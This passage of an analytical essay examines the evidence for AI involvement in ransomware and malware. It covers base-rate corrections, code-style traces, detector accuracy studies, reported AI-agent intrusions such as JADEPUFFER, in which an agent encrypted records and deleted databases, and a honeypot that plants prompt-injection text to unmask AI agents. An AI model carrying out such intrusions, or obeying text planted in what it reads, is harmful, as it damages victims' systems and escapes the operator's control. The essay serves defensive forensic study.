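The total of 2,811 exactly matches the number of 2024 attacks by ten groups in another of the paper's tables, so it leaves out attacks by everyone else. That table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", but the authors counted only eight as AI-enabled. The other two, Play and Medusa, had 539 attacks between them. If all ten were associated with AI, the paper's own method would give 100%. The eight groups' 2,272 attacks would be 43% of the 5,289 attacks that CTIIC counted for 2024. This comparison is rough because CTIIC warns that criminals' own websites often inflate the numbers, but it shows how much the headline figure depended on which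 groups the authors included in the total.

Later in 2025 two well-known security researchers criticized the paper. Kevin Beaumont called it "almost complete nonsense", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. He objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, that this was untrue of many groups he monitored, and that it cited Emotet, a malicious program that had been gone for years. Marcus Hutchins objected that the authors never explained how they had decided that a group used AI, and that some of the groups had disbanded before 2023. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 outbreaks that spread automatically using ordinary code, as examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks".

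Beaumont went further in a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. He argued that companies responding to attacks still see attackers getting in by the same methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, and that "Generative AI ransomware is not a thing." The unchanged methods are good evidence against the paper's picture of AI automating whole attacks. They are weak evidence about whether someone in a ransomware group used a chatbot to write a script, and an outsider who monitors a group would struggle to rule that out. The critics' objection holds even if the true figure isn't near zero, because the authors had no way of knowing it was 80%.

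Critics also raised a conflict of interest. According to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*, Safe Security was funding the collaboration and had two MIT professors on its board. The paper recommends automated, AI-driven assessment of cyber risk and cites a Safe Security blog post about the company's own approach. These connections are a reason to want an independent check, as with the FBI's study of fingerprint examiners, but they don't prove that anyone inflated the number. The faults in the calculation would be just as serious without a sponsor.

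MIT Sloan removed the paper and posted a note that it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". The school also rewrote an article that had carried the 80% claim in its title. The new version, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, no longer refers to the paper. Siegel told reporters that the authors were working on an update as fast as possible. He said the main points were that AI use in ransomware is increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies can prepare. This is much more modest than the claim in the paper's summary that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #61* (2025), which covers the research group's work in the last quarter of 2025, doesn't mention a revised version, and in May 2026 the article's editor's note still described the paper as being updated.

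By then the number had spread. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that AI had "powered" the 2,272 attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Pixel Envy pointed out that TechRadar had earlier published the 80% claim without adding a correction, in an article by the same writer who later covered the criticism. An analyst who used the 80% figure as a base rate would be 99.7% sure of AI involvement if the example test flagged an attack and 29% sure if it did not.

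### Correcting a measured rate

The obvious way to find a base rate is to run a detector on a large random sample and count the flags. The trouble is that the count includes the detector's mistakes. If *p* is the true share of AI cases, the share that the detector flags will be:

observed rate = sensitivity × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the example test would flag 0.09% of cases correctly and 0.999% falsely, for a total of about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate. If an investigator then uses 1.1% as the base rate for interpreting another flag from the same test, the calculated probability of AI involvement is about 50% instead of 8%. The investigator has counted the test's false positives as evidence that AI is common, which makes the next false positive look more convincing. Counts of suspected AI agents on decoy servers can be inflated in the same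 way. At high base rates, the share of cases flagged is too low instead. With a true rate of 80%, the test would flag only 72.2% of cases, because it would miss more AI cases than it falsely flagged.

Rearranging the equation removes the error, provided that someone has measured how often the test goes wrong:

*p* = (observed rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

With the observed rate of 1.089%, this gives (1.089 − 1) / (90 − 1) = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000 again. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

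When AI cases are rare, the answer depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. If that rate were 0.5%, the same observation would imply a base rate of about 0.7%, seven times higher. If it were 1.2%, the formula would give a negative number, and false alarms alone could explain all the flags. To show with 95% confidence that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to check about 3,000 human-made files without a single false alarm.

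Old malware can be used to measure how often a detector wrongly flags code written without AI. *MASCOT-Android* (2026), a study of source code from malicious Android apps, used two detectors to look for traces of LLMs, and they flagged some specimens from before 2018. Criminals didn't have LLMs that could write apps then, so if the dates are right, those flags must be wrong. Suppose a detector flags 12% of the old specimens and 30% of this year's, and it catches 90% of the specimens that were made with LLMs. The estimated share of this year's specimens made with LLMs is then (30 − 12) / (90 − 12), or about 23%.

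Testers can't use the old files to measure sensitivity, however. They need malware that they know was written with AI, including code that people edited afterwards, which is harder to detect. If the sensitivity on such code were only 50%, the corrected rate in the same example would be 47%. The correction also assumes that code written without AI today triggers the detector as often as code written before 2018. That may not be true, since programming languages and habits have changed, and programmers who read a lot of AI-written code may have started to write like it.

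## Signs of AI in code and malware

Investigators can look for two kinds of evidence of AI involvement in a piece of malware's code. Direct traces are parts the program needs to use a model, such as a prompt, a model's name or an API key, which works like a password for a company's AI service. Stylistic traces are coding habits, such as tutorial-like comments, that are common in code written by models but also occur in code written by people.

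### Direct traces

PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor that the security company ESET first identified, contains almost every direct trace of AI use an analyst could look for. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), its GeminiAutomationAgent module contains a hardcoded prompt. The module converts the phone's screen layout to text and sends it to the model gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The model returns an action and a position on the screen, and the malware performs the tap or swipe.

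Analysts can establish all of this by reading the code and watching it run. This evidence leaves almost no doubt that PROMPTSPY's developers designed it to query a model, but it has no bearing on whether a model wrote PROMPTSPY. It also doesn't show which requests succeeded on a victim's phone. The operators can replace the API keys remotely, so the key in a captured sample may not be the one in use.

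Direct traces of AI also do not show that anyone carried out an attack. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* (2026), a study of how well models imitate real malware, lists PromptLock among the AI-powered strains found in the wild. PromptLock uses a model on the local machine to write scripts that steal, encrypt and destroy files, but researchers at New York University built it as an academic prototype.

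Text left over from a chatbot is nearly as strong evidence of AI use as a prompt. ReliaQuest's *A Defender's Field Guide to Spotting AI in Attacks* gives examples such as fragments of a refusal or a cheerful sentence introducing the requested script. Unless someone planted it, such text shows that somebody pasted a chatbot's answer, but not how much of the program came from that answer. ReliaQuest also rates calls to libraries that don't exist as one of the stronger single signs. Models invent library names, but a name that matches no public library could also belong to a private or withdrawn one.

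### What style can show

The strength of a stylistic sign depends on how often people produce it without AI. Google found comments in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, that described certain blocks of code as unused. Google thinks the attackers asked a model for filler to hide the malicious part, and the model labelled the filler as unused. This is good evidence, because a person writing decoy code has an obvious reason not to label it. Google also found that LONGSTREAM, another program from the same campaign, checks the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times for no useful purpose. This is weaker evidence, because a person could produce the repetition by copying and pasting.

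| Trace | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, with code that calls a model | The program can consult AI while it runs | Who or what wrote the program, and whether the calls worked |
| Model name | Which model the program requests | Which model wrote the program, if any |
| API key | Which account the program uses | Whether the attacker stole the key |
| Leftover chatbot reply | Someone pasted a chatbot's answer | How much of the code the chatbot wrote |
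| Placeholder name | Someone copied code without adapting it | Whether it came from a model or a website |
| Invented fact or library | The writer did not check it | Whether the writer was a model or a careless person |
| Tutorial comments, emojis, excessive fallbacks | A model may have written the code | Whether a person simply writes that way |

### Google's zero-day exploit

In May 2026 Google reported that, for the first time, it had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed using AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. This one was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for administering computers, if the attacker already had a valid username and password. Google told the maker about the flaw and thinks it may have prevented a planned mass attack.

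Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that the criminals used a model to help discover the flaw and to help turn it into a working exploit. The evidence for the second claim was the exploit's style: many educational docstrings (explanatory notes inside the code), an invented severity score, detailed help menus, a neat block of code for coloured text, and textbook formatting.

People also write code this way. Python courses teach docstrings, and published security tools often have help menus and coloured output. The criminals were also working with partners, who might have needed instructions. The severity score is harder to explain as human work. It used CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, but a secret flaw has no official score, so a person or a model made it up. A person could have estimated it to advertise the exploit to buyers, but it seems more likely to me that a model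 added it while filling in a standard template.

The style of the script can't show whether a person or a model discovered the flaw. If a person had found it and then asked a model to write the exploit, the docstrings and help menus would look the same as if the model had done both. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is therefore close to 1, even if a model certainly wrote the script.

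Google's evidence for AI discovery was the type of flaw. A developer had written an exception into the program that contradicted its own rule about two-factor authentication. Google argued that conventional scanning tools are designed to find crashes and unsafe handling of input, while language models are good at noticing when code contradicts its developer's intentions. That is a reason to doubt that a conventional scanner found the flaw, but people have been finding such contradictions by reading code since long before language models existed. To support AI discovery, Google would need to show that models find flaws like this much more often than human researchers do, or produce records of the search. It may have evidence that it didn't publish. Google said it doesn't believe the criminals used its own model, Gemini, but that doesn't rule out other companies' models or any that the criminals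 ran themselves.

### Three signs can be one piece of evidence

It is tempting to treat each of Google's signs as further confirmation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a script has docstrings, a help menu and coloured output, and that each has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are independent among AI-made scripts and also among human-made ones, an analyst can multiply the ratios:

3 × 3 × 3 = 27

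But suppose that 60 of every 100 AI-made scripts and 20 of every 100 human-made scripts follow a "tutorial style" that always includes all three signs, and that other scripts have none of them. Each sign alone still has a ratio of 60/20 = 3, and so do all three together, because a script with the docstrings always has the other two signs. In practice a few scripts will break the pattern, and the combined ratio might be slightly above 3.

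The general rule is to ask what each sign adds to the ones before it:

LR(A, B and C) = LR(A) × LR(B, given A) × LR(C, given A and B)

If the base rate is 20%, a likelihood ratio of 27 gives an 87% probability that AI was involved, while a ratio of 3 gives only 43%. An analyst who makes this mistake might publish a claim that is more likely wrong than right.

Google's signs overlap, since the invented score was in the docstrings. Counting how many scripts of known origin have all of them would measure their combined strength as evidence. Human-written security tools would be a good comparison group.

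### The "FULLY FIXED" script

On 3 June 2026 an intruder used stolen credentials to log in to a company's Windows server and ran a script titled "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED". Active Directory (AD) is the Windows system that manages an organisation's users and computers. The script listed users, computers, groups and other information, and compressed the results into a single file. *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration*, by the security company Huntress, calls the script "undeniably AI-generated". Huntress published it on 8 July, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Vibe-Coded Malware Caught in Active Directory Attack*.

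Huntress rebuilt the script from Windows logs, so its analysts could examine the comments and layout. They thought the script's title came from the attacker repeatedly pasting errors into a chatbot until the code worked. As signs of AI, they also pointed to an example server name that nobody had replaced, five different methods of finding the network's main server, brightly coloured messages and a polished web page summarising the stolen data.

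Each sign has another explanation. People also describe scripts they share online as "100% working". The unreplaced server name shows that someone copied the code without adapting it, but Lindsay Kaye told Zorz that placeholder names also turn up in malware because its authors copy examples from the internet. A cautious administrator might add a new fallback each time an old one failed. A person might also have chosen the colours, which the Huntress writer admitted to liking.

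The signs also overlap, since the five methods, the colours and the web page could all reflect one tendency to do more than the job requires. The title and the server name are more independent, but both would also fit a script that the intruder had downloaded from a stranger. AI authorship is still probably the best explanation for the whole combination, particularly in 2026, when so many people write scripts with AI, but "undeniably" is too strong. The evidence that the attacker used a chatbot is weaker still, because the stranger could have used it instead.

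Huntress said that the attack followed a familiar pattern and that AI "isn't changing the game". The intruder's other tools included a legitimate program for copying files to cloud storage and a known tool for finding shared folders.

### Seven builds in six days

Unit 42 used a different kind of sign, the speed of development, to assess the FunkSec ransomware. FunkSec's developers compiled seven variants between 1 and 6 January 2025, and Unit 42 wrote that this pace "suggests LLM-assisted development".

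A compiler, however, produces a new build each time a developer runs it. Changing one line of a ransom note is enough to make a new variant, and a person can do that several times in an afternoon. The FunkSec files contained several project names, including Funksec and Darkfunk, so some of the differences may have been little more than rebranding. Criminals also use builders to generate customised copies automatically. To judge the pace, an analyst would need to know how much code changed between builds and how quickly ransomware developers worked before they had language models. Unit 42 published neither, and without them the number of builds is hardly evidence of AI.

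Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) noted that the group's public scripts had long comments in perfect English, although its members wrote very basic English elsewhere. Check Point saw similar patterns in source code linked to the ransomware. Comparing code with the same group's other writing is more informative than looking at tidy comments alone, but the members could still have copied the scripts or used a translation tool.

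FunkSec also talked about using AI, and it released a chatbot for criminal purposes. But Check Point thought the group had produced one of its messages about AI by giving a model the ransomware's source code and posting the answer. If so, the message isn't evidence that a model wrote the code. Check Point also warned against relying on the group's claims, since FunkSec was eager for attention and had recycled old leaks.

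Several other companies agreed that FunkSec had used AI. Kaspersky described the development as AI-assisted because the code contained generic comments, placeholders, unused functions and commands meant for different operating systems, according to Mexico Business News' *Kaspersky Warns of AI-Powered Ransomware Group FunkSec*. Avast's researchers thought AI had helped write the code but had not generated all of it, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools underpin a new wave of ransomware*.

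These opinions are not independent, for much the same reason that the three signs in the example were not. All eight FunkSec files that Unit 42 listed also appear in Check Point's list of nine. Malpedia's *FunkSec*, a malware catalogue entry, simply cites Check Point. Companies that look at the same files for the same signs can all make the same mistake. AI assistance is still likely here, mainly because of the comments and the group's known interest in AI.

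### Detectors tested on code of known origin

Researchers have measured how well software can recognise AI-written code, which is more than anyone has done for the analysts in these three cases. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, built a detector from two versions of a small language model, one trained on AI-written code and the other on human-written code. For each token, a short chunk of text, the detector compares the probabilities that the two versions give it:

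score = log P(token | AI version) − log P(token | human version)

The detector averages the scores over the file. Researchers tested it on 11,773 files that a model had written or changed and 2,541 human-written ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the human files, the basic detector caught 47.1% of the AI-involved files, averaged over six ways of using a model. A flag is therefore strong evidence of AI involvement, with a likelihood ratio of about 47, but the detector misses more than half of the AI-involved files.

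Much of that performance came from comments. Without them, the detector caught 21.4% of the AI-involved files at the same false positive rate. When it scored only the tokens of the code itself, it caught 6.4%, and the likelihood ratio fell to about 6.

The detector also performed poorly on files that people and models had written together. The researchers measured this with macro F1, which averages performance on the two classes and runs from 0 to 1. The detector scored between 0.87 and 0.89 when a model had written the whole file, but only 0.45 when a model had filled gaps in human code. Labelling every file as human-written would have scored 0.40.

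Versions of the detector wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81% of 19,445 human-written files from repositories created before 2022. The rate for the worst programming language was about ten times the overall rate. When the detector judged individual lines instead of whole files, it wrongly flagged 17% of the human-written lines, so its accuracy on whole files doesn't make a highlighted line proof of AI use.

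The detector did as well on code from four models absent from its training data as on code from the four it was trained on, when the researchers prompted them in the same way. But on another team's dataset, the best version caught only 14.5% of AI-involved files at a 1% false positive rate. After training on that dataset, it caught 94%. The detector had evidently learned a good deal about how each team made its dataset. An investigator with an unfamiliar piece of malware can't retrain it on similar files already labeled as AI-involved or not.

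*AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger drop. Its two million samples include code from 77 models in nine programming languages. The researchers trained detectors on solutions to algorithm problems in three languages, then tested them on other languages and other kinds of software. The average macro F1 was 0.63 on familiar material and 0.20 on new kinds of code, even in familiar languages. Over the whole test, every trained detector did worse than random guessing.

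Some human-written samples were misclassified by every detector, but no AI-written sample was, which is worrying for anyone facing an accusation. The researchers inspected those human-written samples, found no consistent signs of AI, and concluded that the code was unlike the human code used in training. Malware may well differ from that training code too.

These studies used ordinary software. *AI-Generated PowerShell Malware* is closer to what investigators need because it collected real malicious scripts and had models write programs to do the same things. The models' code often differed considerably from the original text but behaved as intended. The study tested the models' abilities rather than a detector, but code generated this way could supply the AI-written samples for a proper detector test. The human-written samples would have to come from malware old enough to rule out AI, like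 the pre-2018 Android specimens in *MASCOT-Android*.

### Naming the model

Published accuracy is much higher for naming the model, which seems to be a harder task. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues, 2025) used 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Its classifier distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.56% accuracy and picked the right model out of five 95.40% of the time. *Code Fingerprints* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 91,804 solutions to programming puzzles and reached 98% accuracy with four candidate models, or 93% on code without comments. Accuracy fell to 70% on Python code without comments when the classifier had trained only on other languages.

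Both studies are closed-set tests, like the firearms studies in which the right gun was always among the candidates. If a model outside the candidate list wrote the code, the classifier will always attribute it to the wrong model. Bisztray and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their classifier couldn't correctly identify GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5, for instance, which Xu and colleagues used a year later. Criminals can also modify open models, so no list of candidates will be complete.

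Identifying which model wrote a piece of code becomes much harder with more candidates. Orel and colleagues tested detectors on 11 model families and human authors, and the best achieved a macro F1 of only 0.33. It labelled nearly half of the code from one family, StarCoder, as human. Average scores were lower still for models missing from the training data, even though their families were represented. An investigator who names a model from style alone should be able to say which models were considered and how often the method returns "none of these".

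### Compiled and edited code

Much malware reaches investigators as compiled programs, which people can't easily read. Compilation removes comments, the most useful evidence in several of these studies. Kaye told Zorz that log messages survive, and that an analyst may notice their uniform structure, good spelling or emojis. Bisztray and colleagues cite earlier research showing that some of a human programmer's style also survives compilation, although identification becomes less accurate. None of the accuracy figures above applies to compiled code.

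Editing can also make code harder to attribute. In one experiment that Bisztray and colleagues describe, deliberate changes to human-written code misled two leading methods of identifying its author in 99% of attempts. Bisztray and colleagues did not test their own classifier on deliberately disguised code.

### Planted and missing signs

Attackers have forged technical evidence before. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. One of its files had a hidden record of the tools used to build it, and the record exactly matched one from malware by Lazarus, a North Korean group. Kaspersky researchers then noticed that the record didn't fit the rest of the file, which was built with a different version of the tools. They concluded that the match was a false flag, planted to make investigators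 blame the wrong source. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

Signs of AI are easier to fake than that record was, because anyone can type a comment or an emoji. An attacker might fake them to look like a beginner with a chatbot, or to hide habits that would identify an experienced group. Contradictions exposed the Olympic Destroyer forgery, but they are less useful for detecting faked signs of AI. Models also generate comments that contradict their code, such as the Slopoly comment that called the script polymorphic, so an analyst could take a forger's mistake as further evidence of AI.

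If an attacker uses an AI model to add comments that falsely suggest AI wrote a program, AI was involved even though it didn't write the program.

The absence of AI signs is poor evidence that a person worked without AI. Based on Xu and colleagues' figures for code without comments, the likelihood ratio for a file the detector doesn't flag is 0.786 / 0.99, or about 0.8, which barely changes the odds that AI wrote it. ReliaQuest expects attackers to remove the obvious signs as those signs become better known. It thinks patterns across a campaign, such as dozens of nearly identical files within a short time, will last longer because attackers can't hide them without changing how they work.

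## Signs of AI in how an intrusion unfolds

Code left on a victim's machine rarely shows whether a person or a program decided to run it, so investigators examine logs of which commands arrived, in what order and when. They look for signs of an agentic loop, a program that sends the result of each command to a language model, runs whatever command the model returns, and repeats.

A model running in a loop can work quickly because it writes a page of code in seconds. When a command fails, the next one tends to address that error. The code often has comments about goals and reasons, since models explain code as they write it. The model may also act on a message it finds in ordinary English, which a conventional scanning tool can't do.

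Other kinds of attacker can produce some of these signs too. The table gives rough expectations, not measurements.

| Sign in the logs | Scripted tool | Person typing | Person with a chatbot | Agentic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New commands within seconds | Yes | Only if prepared beforehand | Seldom, because copying takes time | Yes |
| New code that fits an unexpected error | No | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |
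| Comments explaining each step | Only if its author wrote them | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Actions that require understanding a message | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two columns differ only in speed, so an investigator who says that an agent, rather than a person consulting a chatbot, ran an intrusion is relying almost entirely on timing.

### JADEPUFFER

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced what it considered the first documented ransomware attack by an AI agent, with a language model running the extortion "end-to-end". *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker broke into a server running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and searched it for passwords and keys. The attacker then moved to a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, left a ransom note and deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 payloads,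 the short programs the attacker sent for the servers to run. It named the operator JADEPUFFER and gave "four independent lines of evidence" that a model was running the attack.

The first sign is that comments in the payloads explained the purpose of each step and ranked databases by how worthwhile they were to attack. Sysdig argues that people don't annotate throwaway commands this way, which is probably right, so the comments are good evidence that a model wrote the payloads. But a chatbot would have written the same comments for a person who then pasted the code in. The comments also aren't a reliable record of events. According to one, the attacker had already backed up the data to another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of that.

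Sysdig's most precise evidence is a repair that took 31 seconds. The attacker created an administrator account but failed to log in to it. Twelve seconds later, the attacker tested two possible causes at once. Nineteen seconds after that, the attacker sent 15 lines of code that deleted the account and rebuilt it using a different method and a simpler password, and the next login worked.

Sysdig says a person would need much longer than 31 seconds to read the error, find the cause and write the fix. Hardly anyone could type 15 lines of code in 19 seconds, so it is very unlikely that a person wrote the fix by hand. It is harder to rule out a person using a chatbot, who would have had to copy the result, wait for an answer, paste it and send it within those 19 seconds. That is possible once but would be exhausting over 600 payloads. However, Sysdig published exact times only for this sequence.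 Elsewhere, the attacker took two minutes to add a count of the encrypted records to the ransom note, which a person could easily have done. The full set of delays after failed commands would be much better evidence than one example.

The attacker may not have diagnosed the login problem correctly. Sysdig thinks a missing component had left the password record blank, but the attacker changed both the method and the password, so the successful login doesn't show which change mattered. Other corrections are more convincing. When a storage server replied in an unexpected format, the next payload read that format. When a deletion failed because other data depended on the database, the next payload handled the dependency. A scripted tool could do this only if its author had foreseen those errors.

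The third line of evidence is that the attacker understood planted text. Sysdig says the model read a free-text message on the target and acted in a way that made sense only if it had understood the message, and that this happened again in sessions weeks apart. Sysdig doesn't disclose the message, the action or the delay between them. The delay matters because people understand messages too. Without it, this evidence rules out only conventional tools, whereas a response within two seconds could have been the best evidence in the report.

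The fourth is the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, which is a standard example in developer documentation and also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin. Sysdig says it can't tell whether the model reproduced the address from its training data or the operator supplied a real wallet that happens to match the example. There is practically no chance of two people generating the same address, so the second explanation would require the operator to be whoever already controls the example address. It is far more likely that the address was copied, which a careless person could have done as easily as a model. Sysdig itself labels this evidence "unresolved", so it shouldn't count as support for AI involvement.

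The lines of evidence are also not independent, since a model that writes code quickly and explains it would produce both the comments and the fast repairs. Together, they make it very unlikely that a fixed script or an unaided person carried out the intrusion. The case for ruling out a person using a chatbot is reasonably good, but it depends on the 31-second repair and on how many other repairs were as fast.

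### What the human did

Even if a model chose every command, "end-to-end" overstates its role. According to ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*, Clark later clarified that a human had set up the infrastructure, found the initial credentials and chosen the victim. Sysdig's own report says the origin of the database password is unknown.

Aaron Walton, a threat intelligence analyst at the security company Expel, made a similar objection. In Scholes (2026), *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, he points out that Sysdig gave the name JADEPUFFER to the operator, while later reports applied it to the model. He says the model was "directed by a human operator", who can be held accountable. Walton doesn't dispute that the model carried out the attack, and he and Sysdig mostly disagree about how to describe it.

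Walton also thinks the operator was unskilled, because they didn't provide their own Bitcoin address or make sure that the agent stored the decryption key. But Sysdig left open whether the address was the operator's own. The point about the key may be wrong. Sysdig says the payload printed the key once and never stored or sent it, but the attacker could correct errors only because the payloads' output was coming back. The key may have come back the same way and survived in the agent's session records.

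### The 3AM attack

Bitdefender made a more cautious claim about the ransomware attack on British schools, which it attributed to an affiliate of the 3AM group. It thought a person was choosing the tasks while a model handled the retries. The intrusion lasted from 10 to 19 September 2026 and ended with 37 encrypted machines (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*).

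On 13 September the attacker ran a command and repeated it unchanged 41 seconds later. The attacker changed one part of it 49 seconds after that, then switched to a different Windows tool after another 47 seconds. Switching tools meant rewriting the whole command, but it took about as long as the small edit. Baciu would expect a person writing by hand to take noticeably longer for the rewrite. Across nine retries, the delays ranged from 40 to 101 seconds, whatever the size of the change. The simpler commands before this sequence were two to sixteen minutes apart, and moving to a new task also took minutes.

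The longer pauses between tasks are weak evidence. Anyone takes longer to decide what to do next than to retry something that has just failed. The constant delay is more informative, because a person typing would usually spend longer on bigger changes. But a person using a chatbot would also produce a constant delay, since copying and pasting takes about the same time for one line as for ten, and 40 to 101 seconds is ample time to do it.

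The delays may reflect more than the attacker's thinking time, because they also include the time for a command to run and its result to come back. If the attacker's software collected results at fixed intervals, small and large changes to a command would seem to take equally long. The first retry is a reason to consider this, since the attacker took 41 seconds to resend an unchanged command.

Bitdefender found other signs that a model wrote the commands, including numbered revisions of one script and a call to the schools' backup software that used the wrong port and login method. These signs fit a person using a chatbot as well as they fit a model acting on its own, and Bitdefender couldn't rule out the former without access to the attacker's machine. Baciu also calls the view that a model handled the connections between the schools' networks "interpretation and not a finding". The evidence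 supports a claim that a model probably helped write commands during the intrusion, but it doesn't establish that the commands ran without a person in between.

### The missing comparison

Sysdig and Bitdefender both relied on how long they thought a person would take. So did Roey Eliyahu, head of Salt Security, who told ITPro that a human attacker whose payload fails "waits, reassesses, consults", while an agent retries in under a minute. He may be right, but he gave no measurements.

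To measure the difference, testers could give the same break-in tasks, on the same practice network, to skilled people, scripted tools, people with chatbots and agents. They would record the delay after each failure and how much of the command changed. Suppose that 90 of 100 agent sessions have the steady retries seen in the 3AM attack, compared with 60 of 100 sessions by people with chatbots and 5 of 100 by people working alone. These counts are invented, but they show why the comparison group matters:

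agent against unaided person: 0.90 / 0.05 = 18

agent against person with chatbot: 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5

The same log would be strong evidence that AI was involved and almost no evidence that an agent was in control.

In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) had AI agents attack decoy services and published a second-by-second record of one run, by the model Kimi-K3. The decoy required the agent to write a series of short documents, which it sent 3 to 9 seconds apart. When the decoy rejected one as too short, the agent sent a longer version 5 seconds later. The delays in the 3AM attack look slow by comparison, though a different model with a harder task might well take a minute. The researchers didn't test any people or scripted tools.

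Most research on recognising agents does not address whether an agent or a human carried out an activity. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to identify which agent was browsing a website, but assumed that the site's owner had already established that the visitor was automated. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), in a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, write that knowledge of attacking agents' signatures and behaviour is "almost entirely lacking". The first unanswered question they list is which activity is agentic and which is human-directed. They also expect attackers' agents to blend in with organisations' own administrative agents. Fast, well-fitted retries may therefore come from an organisation's own agents rather than an attacker's.

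Attackers' mistakes can reveal the ground truth. *AI Runs the Hack* (Paganini, 2026) describes a campaign, investigated by Unit 42, in which a Chinese-speaking attacker connected the model DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, a program that lets a model run commands. The attacker then started a file server in the wrong folder, which exposed the agent's complete session logs. Unit 42 concluded that the agent had searched for targets and launched attacks on its own, but that the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation. An investigator who saw only the automated activity could easily have attributed that impact to the agent too. Researchers could match session logs like these with the victims' records to measure how a known agent's activity looks from the victim's side.

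An attacker's own claim to have used AI is less useful. Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* describes another ransomware case, in which the attacker said during negotiations that they had used advanced AI models and agents. This may be true, but extortionists have a reason to make themselves seem formidable.

### Decoys that plant text

Investigators can also set up a test in advance with a honeypot, a decoy computer that looks vulnerable and records what attackers do. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes one that Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, built to catch language models. It imitated a remote-login server at ten internet addresses in various countries. Some of the addresses had domain names that seemed to belong to sensitive government systems.

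Palisade planted messages addressed to language models in the decoy's login screen, files and the output of common commands. This technique, called prompt injection, is an attempt to make a model follow instructions hidden in the material it reads. One message asked the visitor to enter a made-up command that included the name of the first US president. If the visitor did so, the decoy displayed a request for a poem about the visitor's original purpose, which Palisade hoped would reveal the instructions the operator had given the model.

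The planted text was meant to separate language models from ordinary attack software, which wouldn't understand the request. But a person could understand it, so Palisade also measured response times. Its own test agents, which used GPT-4o, typically replied within 1.7 seconds, as did most of the ordinary software that attacked the honeypot. Speed therefore couldn't distinguish an agent from a script, but could help exclude people. Palisade called a visitor a "potential" agent if it obeyed the planted text and a "confirmed" agent if it also replied quickly.

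In about three months the honeypot recorded 8,130,731 interactions and 8 potential agents. One of them had a median response time of 1.7 seconds. Another often took more than 10 seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the instructions. By the same reasoning, JADEPUFFER would have been judged a person, since the delays during the repair were 12 and 19 seconds. Every retry that Bitdefender attributed to a model was even slower. Models and tasks differ, so no single response-time cutoff will suit every case, but investigators should choose one before they see the log.

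### A handful of hits among millions

Eight hits among 8 million interactions could all be mistakes. If no agents visited at all, the expected number of hits would be:

false hits = interactions × false positive rate

| False positive rate | Expected false hits in 8,130,731 interactions |
|---|---:|
| 1 in 100,000 | 81 |
| 1 in 1 million | 8 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.8 |

Even a false positive rate of one in a million, which would be very low for any forensic method, would explain the whole result. By the formula for a study with no errors, Palisade would need about 30 million agent-free interactions without a false positive to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 10 million.

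Ordinary attack software is unlikely to produce false hits, because a script wouldn't enter a made-up command containing Washington's name by chance. People are the more likely source, since someone exploring the server by hand might notice the strange message and try the command out of curiosity. Many of the 8 million interactions may have come from software that never displayed the text to anyone. If only 1% involved a visitor who could have responded, about one in 10,000 of those visitors would have to follow the text to produce eight false hits, which is easy to believe.

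The later results look similar. By December 2025, the project's public results page, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, listed 16,629,593 interactions, 14 potential agents and 3 confirmed ones. Since the paper, the number of interactions had roughly doubled and the number of potential agents had nearly doubled. If the potential agents were real, one might expect their share of interactions to have risen during 2025 as AI agents became more capable and more common. A roughly constant rate could come from a small, steady number of curious people, or from a growing number of agents that were getting better at ignoring planted text.

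Ten of the 14 hits came from just three internet addresses, so the hits weren't 14 separate attackers. Two of those addresses were almost consecutive and may have belonged to the same party. None of the ten hits passed the speed test, which fits people returning to experiment, although slow agents could have done the same. The three confirmed agents each came from a different address and appeared once. They are better evidence, because few people could read and answer that quickly. But Palisade's paper prints examples of the planted text, so anyone who read it could have written a script that gave the expected response. A false positive rate of about one in 5.5 million for the two tests combined would also be enough to produce all three.

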